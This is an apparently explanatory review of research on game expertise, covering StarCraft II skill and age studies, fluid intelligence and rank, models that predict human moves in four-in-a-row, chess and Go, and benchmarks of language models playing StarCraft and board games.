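Thompson and colleagues collected one game from each of 3,360 players. The players were 3,305 volunteers in the six leagues from Bronze to Masters and 55 professionals whose tournament games were available online. The researchers then tested which measures best separated players two levels apart, because neighbouring leagues overlapped too much.

Thompson and colleagues used a "forest" of 1,000 decision trees for each comparison. A decision tree sorts players with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their delay is below 700 milliseconds, and the forest combines the answers of all its trees. To test a measure's importance, researchers can shuffle its values among the players and see how much worse the forest sorts them. Thompson and colleagues also added a column of random numbers, and counted a measure as useful only if it was clearly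 more important than the random column.

| Groups compared | Players classified correctly | Result of always guessing the larger group | Importance of the delay before the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and Gold | 82% | 77% | 2nd |
| Silver and Platinum | 78% | 70% | 1st |
| Gold and Diamond | 79% | 59% | 1st |
| Platinum and Masters | 81% | 57% | 1st |
| Diamond and professional | 97% | 94% | 4th |

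(The paper gives 78 percent for guessing in the first row, but its player numbers work out to 77.)

Twelve measures were useful in at least one comparison, but only six in all five. Building workers helped to distinguish players in the lower leagues from one another, but not Diamond players from professionals. The rate of assigning hotkeys ranked seventh in importance in the Bronze–Gold comparison but second in the Diamond–professional one, where actions per minute also overtook the delay.

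Thompson and colleagues suggest that practice makes some tasks automatic, which frees attention for learning others. By the Diamond league, most players may build workers without much thought, so worker production no longer distinguishes them from better players. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. Researchers could do so by giving players an extra mental task and checking whether those in higher leagues still built workers at the same rate.

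The result matters for research on expertise, which often compares only beginners with experts. When Thompson and colleagues compared Bronze players with professionals, selecting units by hotkey looked much more important than the delay. But the delay had been more important in every run of the four comparisons below professional level.

The evidence for the change at the top is weaker than the evidence for the change in the lower leagues because it depends on 55 professional games, which came from a major tournament instead of the online ladder. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 125 players from each league and no professionals, the importance of workers still declined.

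### Slower responses after 24

Thompson, Blair and Henrey (2014), in *Over the Hill at 24*, used the same 3,305 volunteers, who were between 16 and 44, to study age. They averaged each player's delay before the first action, which they called looking-doing latency, over the whole game. They then fitted a line that could bend at some age $K$:

$$\log L = a_{\text{league}} + b_1 \cdot \text{age} + b_2 \cdot \max(0,\ \text{age} - K)$$

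Here $L$ is the player's average delay, and $a_{\text{league}}$ gives each league its own starting level. The last term is zero until the player reaches age $K$, so $b_2$ measures any extra slowing after that. The line fitted best with $K$ at 24. Age had no clear effect before then, and responses were slower with each additional year of age afterwards. The confidence interval for $K$ runs from 20 to 29, so the result is less precise than the paper's title suggests.

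A typical Bronze player aged 39 took about 150 milliseconds longer to respond than one aged 24. Over the 200 or so cycles of looking and acting in a 15-minute game, that adds up to 30 seconds. The delay per response is about 15 percent of the difference in speed between Bronze players and professionals, so age matters much less than skill.

The slowing did not differ significantly between leagues, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that expertise doesn't protect players from it. The evidence for this is limited, though, because Masters players averaged 20.7 years of age with a standard deviation of 3, so the sample must have included few experts much over 30.

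Older players also used a wider range of hotkeys than younger players in the same league, gave more attack orders through the mini-map, and built fewer units that need careful targeting. Thompson and colleagues suggest that older players compensate for slower responses by choosing simpler strategies and making better use of the interface. The rate at which players built workers showed no sign of declining with age.

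Comparing players within leagues makes compensation hard to establish. If a player's league depends on speed and knowledge of the game, a slow player in Platinum must know more than a fast one, even if neither has changed style to make up for a weakness. Any group that is slower on average will therefore appear to compensate. For the same reason, if older players knew more about the game, they would tend to be slower than younger players in the same league even if nobody slowed down with age. This probably doesn't explain the whole age difference in speed, because older players were also more common in the lower leagues, where responses are slower.

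The paper's broader statement that "cognitive decline begins around 24" goes beyond the evidence. The study compared players of different ages in about 2011 and found a difference in one kind of response, but it did not follow individual players to see whether they slowed as they aged.

### Rank and fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Psychologists often measure it with matrix tests, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* (2017), Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues gave such a test to 56 experienced players of League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2.

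Test scores and rank correlated at 0.44, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The paper's 95 percent interval is 0.24 to 0.60, slightly narrower than the 0.20 to 0.63 given by the usual formula. Rank correlated more weakly, at 0.26, with one test of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and had no clear correlation with two others. Rank was also unrelated to scores on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes, which is surprising for a team game.

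Kokkinakis and colleagues included Dota 2 only in a second analysis, which compared ratings across three age groups for 17,861 League of Legends players and 286 Dota 2 players. In both games, players aged 22 to 27 had the highest ratings. In two shooting games, players aged 13 to 21 did at least as well as those aged 22 to 27. Fluid intelligence also peaks in the twenties, so the pattern fits the idea that League of Legends and Dota 2 depend on it. But this is much weaker evidence than the test scores, because experience, free time and motivation also vary with age, and the Dota 2 players were all spectators of one tournament.

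Later studies have produced mixed results:

| Study | Game | Test | Relation to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2017 | League of Legends | matrix test | 0.44 |
| Röhlcke and colleagues, 2018 | Dota 2 | matrix test | −0.03, not significant |
| Eriksson Sörman and colleagues, 2022 | Dota 2 | gambling task | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Miller, 2025 | League of Legends | matrix test | 0.42 |

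Miller's *One Step Closer to Greater Understanding!* (2025) came close to reproducing the original result in the same game. *Time on task matters most in video game expertise* (Röhlcke, Bäcklund and colleagues, 2018) found no such relation among 117 Dota 2 players. The estimate was close to zero in a sample twice the size of the 2017 one, though it isn't directly comparable with a plain correlation because the model held the number of matches played and several other factors constant. In the study's main sample of 304 players, working memory made no significant difference to rating either, and the number of matches was by far the best predictor.

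Eriksson Sörman, Eriksson Dahl and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships between Dota 2 expertise and decision-making ability*, came closer to testing decisions. They asked 337 Dota 2 players to choose repeatedly between four buttons that won and lost virtual money. Two buttons paid 100 per click but lost 1,250 over every ten clicks, a net loss of 250. The other two paid 50 per click but lost 250 over every ten, a net gain of 250. The players had to discover this for themselves. Higher-ranked players did slightly better, but the correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in rank, while the number of matches played accounts for more than 30 percent.

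Research on other abilities is similarly limited. *Cognitive expertise in esport experts* (Miao, He and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies with 1,085 participants across many games. The average expert scored 0.37 standard deviations above the average amateur, which is better than about 65 percent of amateurs. The advantage was largest on spatial tests, at 0.82 standard deviations, and was not significant for problem solving. *The relationship between esports and cognitive function* (Lu, Lee and Yoon, 2026) found only nine studies of competitive players that met its criteria, and most of them tested people only once. Lu, Lee and Yoon conclude that researchers can't yet tell whether competitive gaming improves these abilities or people who already have them become better players.

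### Who stays in the sample

The people in these studies are unlike the average player. Masters players made up 2 percent of the StarCraft II ladder but 19 percent of Thompson and colleagues' volunteers. Bronze players made up 20 percent of the ladder but only 5 percent of the volunteers, and even the Bronze volunteers had about 200 hours of experience. Only 29 volunteers said they were women. Each volunteer also submitted a single game and may have picked a good one.

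Leaving out people who quit is a bigger problem. Kokkinakis et al. and Röhlcke et al. both included only players with more than 100 ranked games. Suppose 100 people start playing and half of them learn slowly. If 40 of the slow learners quit early, a study will find 50 fast learners and 10 slow ones. Those 10 may have reached good ratings through persistence, so learning speed will seem to matter less than it did among the original 100. Röhlcke et al. suggest that something like this could explain why they found no effect of fluid intelligence.

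Quitting can also make practice look more effective than it is. People who improve may enjoy the game and keep playing, so high-rated players would have played more matches even if the later ones taught them nothing. In both Dota 2 samples, players with more matches had much higher ratings, but among more than 17,000 League of Legends players whose ratings had settled, Kokkinakis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between games played and rating. The studies covered different games and recruited players differently, but no one appears to have established which difference explains the conflicting results.

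A player's rank measures how well they currently play, but it is much weaker evidence of why they play that well. Two players may have the same rating even though one learned quickly and the other needed thousands more games.

### The same players over time

Comparisons between leagues can't show how one person improves. The average Masters player responds faster than the average Bronze player, but this doesn't mean a particular Bronze player would reach Masters with another 800 hours of practice. Researchers have to follow the same people over time, which they can do because many players have kept replays of almost every game they played.

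In *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023) analysed 81,655 replays from 107 StarCraft II players. They converted each player's response delay in each game into the league where that delay would be typical. In a subset of 18 players, 1,000 games of experience (about 250 hours) was associated with an improvement of roughly 1.3 leagues, though some players improved faster than others.

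In the same study, players who switched from their usual race to another lost only about a quarter of a league. A 2013 expansion that added seven new units caused no detectable loss among the 32 players with enough games before and after it. These players had evidently learned something more general than a fixed set of moves. But the study measured only speed and did not compare win rates. Someone playing an unfamiliar race may act just as quickly but make worse decisions.

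Records over time can also show how people practise. *Mind the gap* (Vardal, Bonometti and colleagues, 2022) studied 162,417 League of Legends players and found that those who spread their games over a longer period ended up performing better than those who crammed them together. This agrees with laboratory experiments on learning physical skills. However, the players chose their own schedules, so those who took breaks may have differed from the others in motivation or in how they used their practice. The paper also describes a study of the shooting game Halo: Reach, in which people who played four to eight matches a week improved most per match, while those who played more than 64 a week improved most per month. An ambitious player with plenty of time might therefore do better by playing more often, even if they improve less per match.

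## Models that predict the moves people make

To study why players choose one action over another, researchers build models that predict the move a person will make in a given position. Such a model can be a poor player and still predict accurately, as long as it reproduces the person's mistakes as well as their good moves.

Strong programs don't help much in predicting the moves people make. AlphaGo Zero beat a network trained on human games but predicted professionals' moves less accurately than that network did. A program's winning move shows what a player should have done. To predict a serious mistake, a model needs to include a cause of the mistake, such as a missed threat. Researchers can then check whether people make the mistake for the same reason.

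### Planning in four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. The first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so looking ahead helps, but the patterns that matter are few enough to list. Chess has too many to list, and the usual laboratory tasks are too small for anyone to plan far ahead.

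The model first gives each position $s$ a quick score:

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\big[\phi_i(s,\text{self}) - \phi_i(s,\text{opponent})\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ measures how much of feature $i$ a player has, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. The features are closeness to the centre, two adjacent pieces with room to make four, two separated pieces with room to make four, three pieces with the fourth square open, and a completed four. The model also adds random noise and adjusts the weights according to whose turn it is.

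The model then looks ahead with a limited tree search. It lists the possible moves, discards those that score much worse than the best one, and extends whichever line currently looks best, assuming each side picks its own best move. After each step, it stops with a fixed probability. Before each search, it randomly selects some of the patterns on the board to ignore, to imitate lapses of attention.

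Suppose Black must choose between moves A and B. A pair of adjacent pieces is worth 1 point and three in a row is worth 4. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the noise and the other features. Move A gives Black four pairs but leaves White with one, while move B gives Black two pairs and blocks White's pair.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Before White replies | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
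| After White's best reply | 4 − 4 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| The same, if the model overlooks White's three in a row | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

A looks better at first, so the search extends it and finds that White can turn the pair into three in a row. The search then tries B, where White can only make a pair, and the model plays B. It would have played A if it had stopped before considering White's replies, or if it had searched just as far but ignored White's three in a row.

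A single move can't show whether a player failed to look ahead or failed to notice something, but a large set of moves can, because some mistakes fit only one explanation. For example, someone who misses an immediate win probably failed to notice it, since seeing it takes no planning.

### Fitting the model to people

Van Opheusden and colleagues had 40 people play one another and fitted the model's ten settings to each person. Because of the noise and the lapses, the model can choose different moves in the same position, and no simple formula gives the probability of each move. The team estimated these probabilities by simulation, comparing the model's moves with the person's, and searched for the settings that made the person's moves most likely.

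The model predicted 40.8 percent of moves that it had not seen during fitting. With half the board empty, a random guess would be right about 6 percent of the time. The predictions got worse when the team removed the patterns, the search or the lapses.

Another 30 people then played for about three and a half hours, spread over five sessions, and their Elo ratings rose by 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for about 36 points of this, fewer lapses account for 46, and better weights account for none. Planning depth, which is the length of the line the model rates highest when its search stops, grew by about one move. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time can't explain the increase. Van Opheusden and colleagues found a similar increase among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

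An "expert" in this study is someone with a few hours of practice, so the result may not extend to people who have played chess for decades. The model's depth estimates of four to six moves are also uncertain. They are higher than people report, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled, and a more sensible stopping rule gives lower estimates. The link between depth and playing strength held in every version of the model that included search, so the increase in depth is better supported than the exact number.

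According to the model, people given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 planned further ahead but played no better, because they also overlooked more. It is odd that extra time would make people less attentive, and the model may be counting some other kind of error as a lapse of attention.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be connected. When people rebuilt one position from memory, practised players reproduced a three in a row 84 percent of the time and novices 42 percent. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in such patterns more quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan further ahead.

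### Maia and its successors

Chess has far more data than four-in-a-row. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks similar to AlphaZero's. Each network learned to predict the human move, rather than the best one, from 12 million Lichess games between players in a single rating band. The bands range from 1100 to 1900.

The tests left out the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This table gives each program's accuracy on the rating band it predicted best:

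| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at the deepest search tested | 41.1% |
| Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at its strongest | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% |

Chess sites often make an engine easier to beat by limiting how far it searches, but this doesn't make it play like a weaker person. The strongest version of Stockfish was usually the best at predicting moves, even those of fairly weak players. Each Maia network, by contrast, was most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on. Maia Chess's *Introducing Maia* concludes that there is a "1100-rated style", so weaker players' moves can't just be good moves mixed with random blunders. The styles overlap a good deal, though, with the 1100 and 1900 networks choosing the same move in 65 percent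 of positions.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as an input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie to predict how long people think and when they resign, as well as their moves. The highest published accuracy appears to be that of Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

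| Model | Human moves predicted | Uses earlier moves in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | no |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | no |
| Allie | 55.7% | yes |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | yes |

Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 comes partly from the difference shown in the last column, not only from a better network. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plan, and Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it received the previous seven positions.

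Search helped Allie match human moves only for players rated about 2300 or higher, and a small amount of search made the original Maia less accurate. Only strong players may look far ahead in fast games, or this kind of search may be a poor imitation of how weaker players look ahead.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) continued training Maia on the games of individual players, which raised its accuracy at predicting their moves by more than 4 percentage points. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the resulting models identified the player 98 percent of the time. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone, so players evidently make distinctive mistakes. Training required about 5,000 games per player. The model in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) needed only 20, because it starts from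 what it has already learned about a similar player. Its accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 percent.

These figures are unlikely to approach 100 percent, because people with the same rating choose different moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it misses this variability. Suppose that 60 percent of players choose one move in a position and 40 percent choose another. A model that always picks the first move is right 60 percent of the time, while a model that picks each move as often as people do is right only 52 percent, even though it describes the players better.

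### Human-style play in Go and real-time games

KataGo has a separate network that predicts human moves in Go. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set it to imitate players of a given rank, or professionals of a given year as far back as 1800. It normally runs alongside the main network, so one program can estimate both how good a move is and how likely a person is to play it. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using these estimates to choose which mistakes a student should review. If even a somewhat stronger player would probably miss the right move, the mistake may not be worth much time.

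If a network trained to predict people's moves always plays the most likely one, it leaves out the unusual choices people make, and if it follows its probabilities exactly, it will sometimes play very unlikely moves. Hsueh and Ikeda found in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (2024) that a compromise between the two came closer to the intended strength. They also made the play more human-like by adjusting each move's probability for its distance from the previous move.

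AlphaStar's imitation stage also predicted people's actions in StarCraft II, but checking for exact matches makes less sense in a real-time game, where many actions are nearly identical and timing matters. *Amadeus* (2026) describes earlier work that learned individual styles in chess and Rocket League, a real-time game of football played with cars.

### Whether a good prediction explains the move

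Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained an ordinary neural network on almost 10 million games from a mobile version of four-in-a-row. It predicted 41.7 percent of moves, while the planning model, with the same settings for all users, predicted 34.9 percent. The network has no explicit search or lapses, and its accuracy alone doesn't explain why people made those moves.

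However, the network did show where the planning model was wrong. Comparing the model directly with people is difficult because most positions occur only once, so a move the model did not predict may just be a random choice. If the network predicts the move, there is probably a pattern behind it. Kuperwajs and colleagues found that the planning model often failed to block an immediate threat because it had discarded the defensive move before looking ahead. People did not systematically make this error. Giving such threats extra weight closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network.

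*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that similar moves can come from different processes. The team selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at a novice setting but finds the best move at an expert one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate at every skill setting. Retraining only the network's last layer raised its accuracy at the lowest setting from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

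At the novice setting, then, Maia-2 still represents threats that its moves don't address. Human novices may do the same, but eye movements in four-in-a-row suggest they don't. In most of van Opheusden and colleagues' examples of a player overlooking an important square, the player never looked at it.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised Maia-3's rating setting from 700 to 2500 and found that the computation behind certain attacking moves shifted 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. Litman compares this shift to the deeper planning of human experts, but using a deeper layer does not mean looking more moves ahead. The shift also occurred for quiet moves and blunders, and it was no larger for puzzles with a checkmate in three moves than for those with a checkmate in one.

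Evidence about the process has to come from something other than the moves a model was fitted to, such as response times. Van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for when to stop searching to their planning model, then used the size of the resulting search to predict how long each person would think. The predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with people's thinking times. Allie's predictions had a correlation of 0.70, but Allie had trained on thinking times. The lower figure is better evidence of a shared process, because the planning model's settings came only from the moves. Allie's opponents also noticed that it sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable.

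Eye movements are a more specific test because they show which squares a person considered. In games by ten people, the squares the planning model searched correlated at 0.54 with the squares the players looked at. The correlation was strongest for the next move but still detectable seven moves ahead. A model that only matched moves to patterns would not be expected to predict this. The result is therefore the best evidence that people search roughly as the model does, although it leaves much of where they looked unexplained.

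Asking observers to tell the model from a person is a weaker test. Thirty people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and correctly identified the player as human or computer only 55 percent of the time. A network that copied people's moves by some other process could be just as hard to tell from a person.

Unfamiliar positions could distinguish between models that agree on ordinary ones. The planning model has had some success with new tasks. After van Opheusden and colleagues fitted it to people's games, it correctly predicted 59 percent of their choices between two moves in positions chosen to be difficult, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ring attack would be a good test of KataGo's human-style network. Amateurs can usually save the ring, so if the network failed to save it when set to their rank, it would be imitating their usual moves without evaluating the position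 as they do.

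## Language models playing StarCraft and other known games

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and KataGo each learned one game by playing it an enormous number of times. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and can attempt almost any game that someone describes to them. By autumn 2026 they had become much better at chess, but they still played StarCraft like beginners. The software that connects them to a game also affects their results, sometimes enough to change which model looks stronger.

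### From a prompt to a move

A language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so it can't play a game by itself. It needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, advises developers that each prompt should include the rules, the current position, the moves so far, the side the model is playing and the format for its answer. The model writes its reasoning and then a move, and the harness makes that move in the game.

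Kaggle tells developers not to give the model a list of legal moves. If the model chooses an illegal move, the harness sends it an explanation of the mistake and prompts it again. These choices partly determine what the game tests. A list would spare the model from working out what the rules allow, and if the model had no second attempt, one slip in notation could lose a game it was winning.

Models do make mistakes about rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and checked their answers against an exact simulator. The best of the four was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

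| Task | Answers that were exactly right |
|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting position | 65.3% |

Small errors add up over several moves. If the model had an independent 95.6 percent chance of getting each move right, it would have the correct position after five moves 80 percent of the time. The actual figure was lower, partly because the model also had to work out the starting position. In chess it produced a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15 percent of the time. But a player needs only one good legal move each turn, so a model that can't list every legal move may still play reasonable chess.

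Some of the errors arose because the models expected a more familiar game. In one game that allowed movement in only four directions, the models proposed diagonal moves. In a farming game, they applied two common-sense rules that the formal description left out. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the rules with random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over five moves fell from 73.4 to 64.3 percent. With unrelated dictionary words, it fell to 52.3 percent. Familiar names evidently help, but the model could often apply rules without them. Several generations of models have followed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models would probably score higher.

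In a real-time game, test developers also have to decide whether the game waits while the model reasons. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of six strategy games, runs StarCraft II both ways. It scores planning by measures such as how well the model uses its resources, and speed by measures such as actions per minute. If a model plays well only when the game waits, its problem is speed, not strategy. Most tests give less specific results. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier real-time strategy tests for using fixed scenarios and not examining different strategic demands separately.

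### Brood War in real time

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, published in September 2026, reports results from 171 real-time matches between language models in *Brood War*, an expansion of the original StarCraft. The models ran as coding agents, which can issue commands, write scripts and start copies of themselves to handle part of a task. Swerdlow tested some models at several effort settings, which control how much they reason before acting.

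| Model and effort setting | Wins–losses | APM | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Codex Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Codex Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

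Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Astra and Sol are OpenAI models. There are 171 ways to pair 19 players, and each of the leading entries played 18 games, so every entry seems to have played every other entry once.

A player with a true win rate of 81.5 percent wins 18 games in a row with probability $0.815^{18}$, or about 2.5 percent. The 95 percent interval for Astra's win rate at the highest setting therefore runs from about 81 to 100 percent. By Elo's formula, the lower end corresponds to a lead of roughly 260 points over a typical opponent in this group.

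The extra-high setting's perfect record is weak evidence that more reasoning made Astra stronger. If the extra-high and medium settings were equally good and lost two of their 36 combined games, the medium setting would take both losses by chance about 24 percent of the time.

The interval also applies only to opponents like these, some of which did very little. In one game, xAI's Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. Swerdlow concludes that no model played above beginner level, and that a beginner could have won every game with a "photon rush", an early attack using cannons built near the enemy base. The models played only one another, so he bases this judgement on watching the games rather than on results against people, but the mistakes he describes are basic enough to make it believable. AlphaStar, by comparison, ranked above more than 99.7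 percent of StarCraft II players with each race.

Many of the mistakes involved coordination. The Codex agents often started separate copies to run the economy, produce units and control the army, but these copies hardly communicated. The one controlling the army sent each new unit straight into battle, even though the others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it was much better at gathering units for one attack. The agents apparently had some of the skills they needed but didn't combine them well, which may reflect the way they divided the work as much as the model's knowledge of strategy.

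Speed is harder to assess. The leading entries made between 8 and 26 actions a minute, while people playing StarCraft II typically make 30 to 300. Codex's most effective tactic was to send a single worker to harass the enemy's workers. This worked because opponents often spent dozens of seconds reasoning about how to respond and did nothing else, whereas a person would deal with that worker and keep building.

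Swerdlow suggests that some models may have done better at lower effort because they lost less time to reasoning. The results in the table aren't enough to tell whether this is right. Sol won 12, 13 and 11 games at its three settings, and luck could easily produce differences that small. Astra won more games at settings where it took fewer actions. Tang and colleagues' software can pause the game while a model reasons, and repeating the matches that way would show how much of the models' weakness comes from slowness.

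### One hour to write a program

In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, a test from October 2026, McPheeters (2026) gave each of nine models one hour to write a C++ program that plays Brood War. As in Huang and Xiao's StarCraft II experiment, the finished program plays without the model, so it can react as quickly as any other program despite the model's slow reasoning.

The model starts with the source code of three demonstration programs, two standard software libraries, and a program that only gathers minerals. It can compile its program, play practice games and read summaries of them, but it has no internet access. Whatever is in its folder when the hour ends becomes its entry.

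McPheeters ran each model five times, producing five programs per model. Each program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive programs written by people and the three demonstration programs. A model's score is the percentage of games its programs won. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much to run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 37 and 39.

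The same model can write a better or worse program on different attempts. Argon's best and worst programs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 points for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. Some of this spread is due to luck in the matches. A program with a true win rate of 38 percent would have a standard error of about 3 points over 234 games, and the best and worst of five equally good programs would typically be up to 7 points apart. The spreads for Astra and Opus 5.5 are hardly larger than that, but Argon's programs evidently differed in quality.

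Astra's programs won only 7 percent of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, which is an Elo deficit of roughly 450 points. The models had only an hour to write their programs, a limit that the human programmers didn't face, and the results don't show how much of the gap would remain after a week of work. On the other hand, McPheeters points out that real tournaments between programs are much harder than these matches, which were played on three two-player maps.

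This test mainly measures programming. A model needs some knowledge of StarCraft to decide what its program should do, but a sound strategy helps little if the code fails. The test also measures how well a model uses practice games during the hour. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents, although Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker ones. With nine models, it is hard to tell whether the practice raised the scores or better models chose harder practice.

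The 13 opponents used for scoring are also the practice opponents, so a program could do well by exploiting their habits. Its score may then overstate how well it would do against others. McPheeters could check this by adding a few opponents that the models never play during the hour.

McPheeters compared the StarSkirmish scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many general benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.26, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. McPheeters suggests that companies may have tuned their models for the most popular benchmarks, which would make those scores less informative. That is possible, but the correlation is uncertain because it is based on nine models, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. The StarSkirmish scores did correlate with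 results on programming-contest problems and unusual machine-learning tasks, which is consistent with StarSkirmish being mainly a programming test.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Google and Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models. A knockout ranks players poorly because half of them leave after one round. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the final ranking would instead come from over a hundred matches between every pair of models. At the time, Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* described many language models as playing at an amateur level and mentioned illegal moves and "absurd resignations". Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later reported a significant improvement in chess over the Gemini 2.5 generation and announced the addition of Werewolf, a hidden-role game played entirely through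 conversation.

Playing every pair equally often becomes expensive as the number of models grows. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how Game Arena now chooses its matches. After each batch, the system fits ratings with Elo's formula and calculates a confidence $q$ that the higher-rated model of each pair really is the better one. A pair plays its full quota of $T$ games while $q$ is at most 0.95. Above that, the quota falls to

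$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\left[1 - \left(\frac{q-0.95}{0.05}\right)^3\right]$$

If $T$ is 100 and $q$ is 0.98, the fraction in the inner brackets is 0.6 and its cube is 0.216, so the quota is 78 games. The quota reaches zero when $q$ reaches 1.

By November 11, 2026, 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 matches in ten games. Full quotas would have required 384,200 matches and cost $3.8 million instead of $1.4 million. To test how playing fewer matches affects the rankings, Plomecka and colleagues applied their method to the records of an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played every pairing in full. Using 24 percent of the games, the method put 98.9 percent of the pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament. They checked the method against recorded games only for chess.

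### Ten games in one ranking

The ten games are chess, checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex (a connection game with hidden stones), a bargaining game, a word game similar to Codenames, and a cooperative coin-collecting game. Their scores use different units, so the ranking keeps only whether a model won, drew or lost each match. It then looks for the set of ratings that makes

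$$\sum_{g} \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{m \in g} \log P(\text{result of match } m)$$

as large as possible. Here $g$ is a game, $N_g$ is the number of matches in that game, and $P$ comes from Elo's formula (a draw counts as half a win and half a loss). Dividing by $N_g$ gives every game the same total weight. Without it, poker would count more than three times as much as chess, simply because the models played 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches.

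The table gives the five highest combined ratings and each model's place in five of the games. A dash means the model has not played that game.

| Model | Combined rating | Chess | Four in a row | Dots and boxes | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1st | 1st | 39th | 1st | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 5th | 2nd | 5th | 5th | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 8th | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | – |
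| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 9th | 16th | 12th | 2nd | 3rd |

Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last of all 39 models in dots and boxes, in which players take turns drawing lines and score by completing squares. Its single combined rating hides this weakness. That rating makes Carbon a 60 percent favourite against Fable 5.2, but Fable leads by 907 points in the dots-and-boxes ratings, so it should win that game more than 99 percent of the time.

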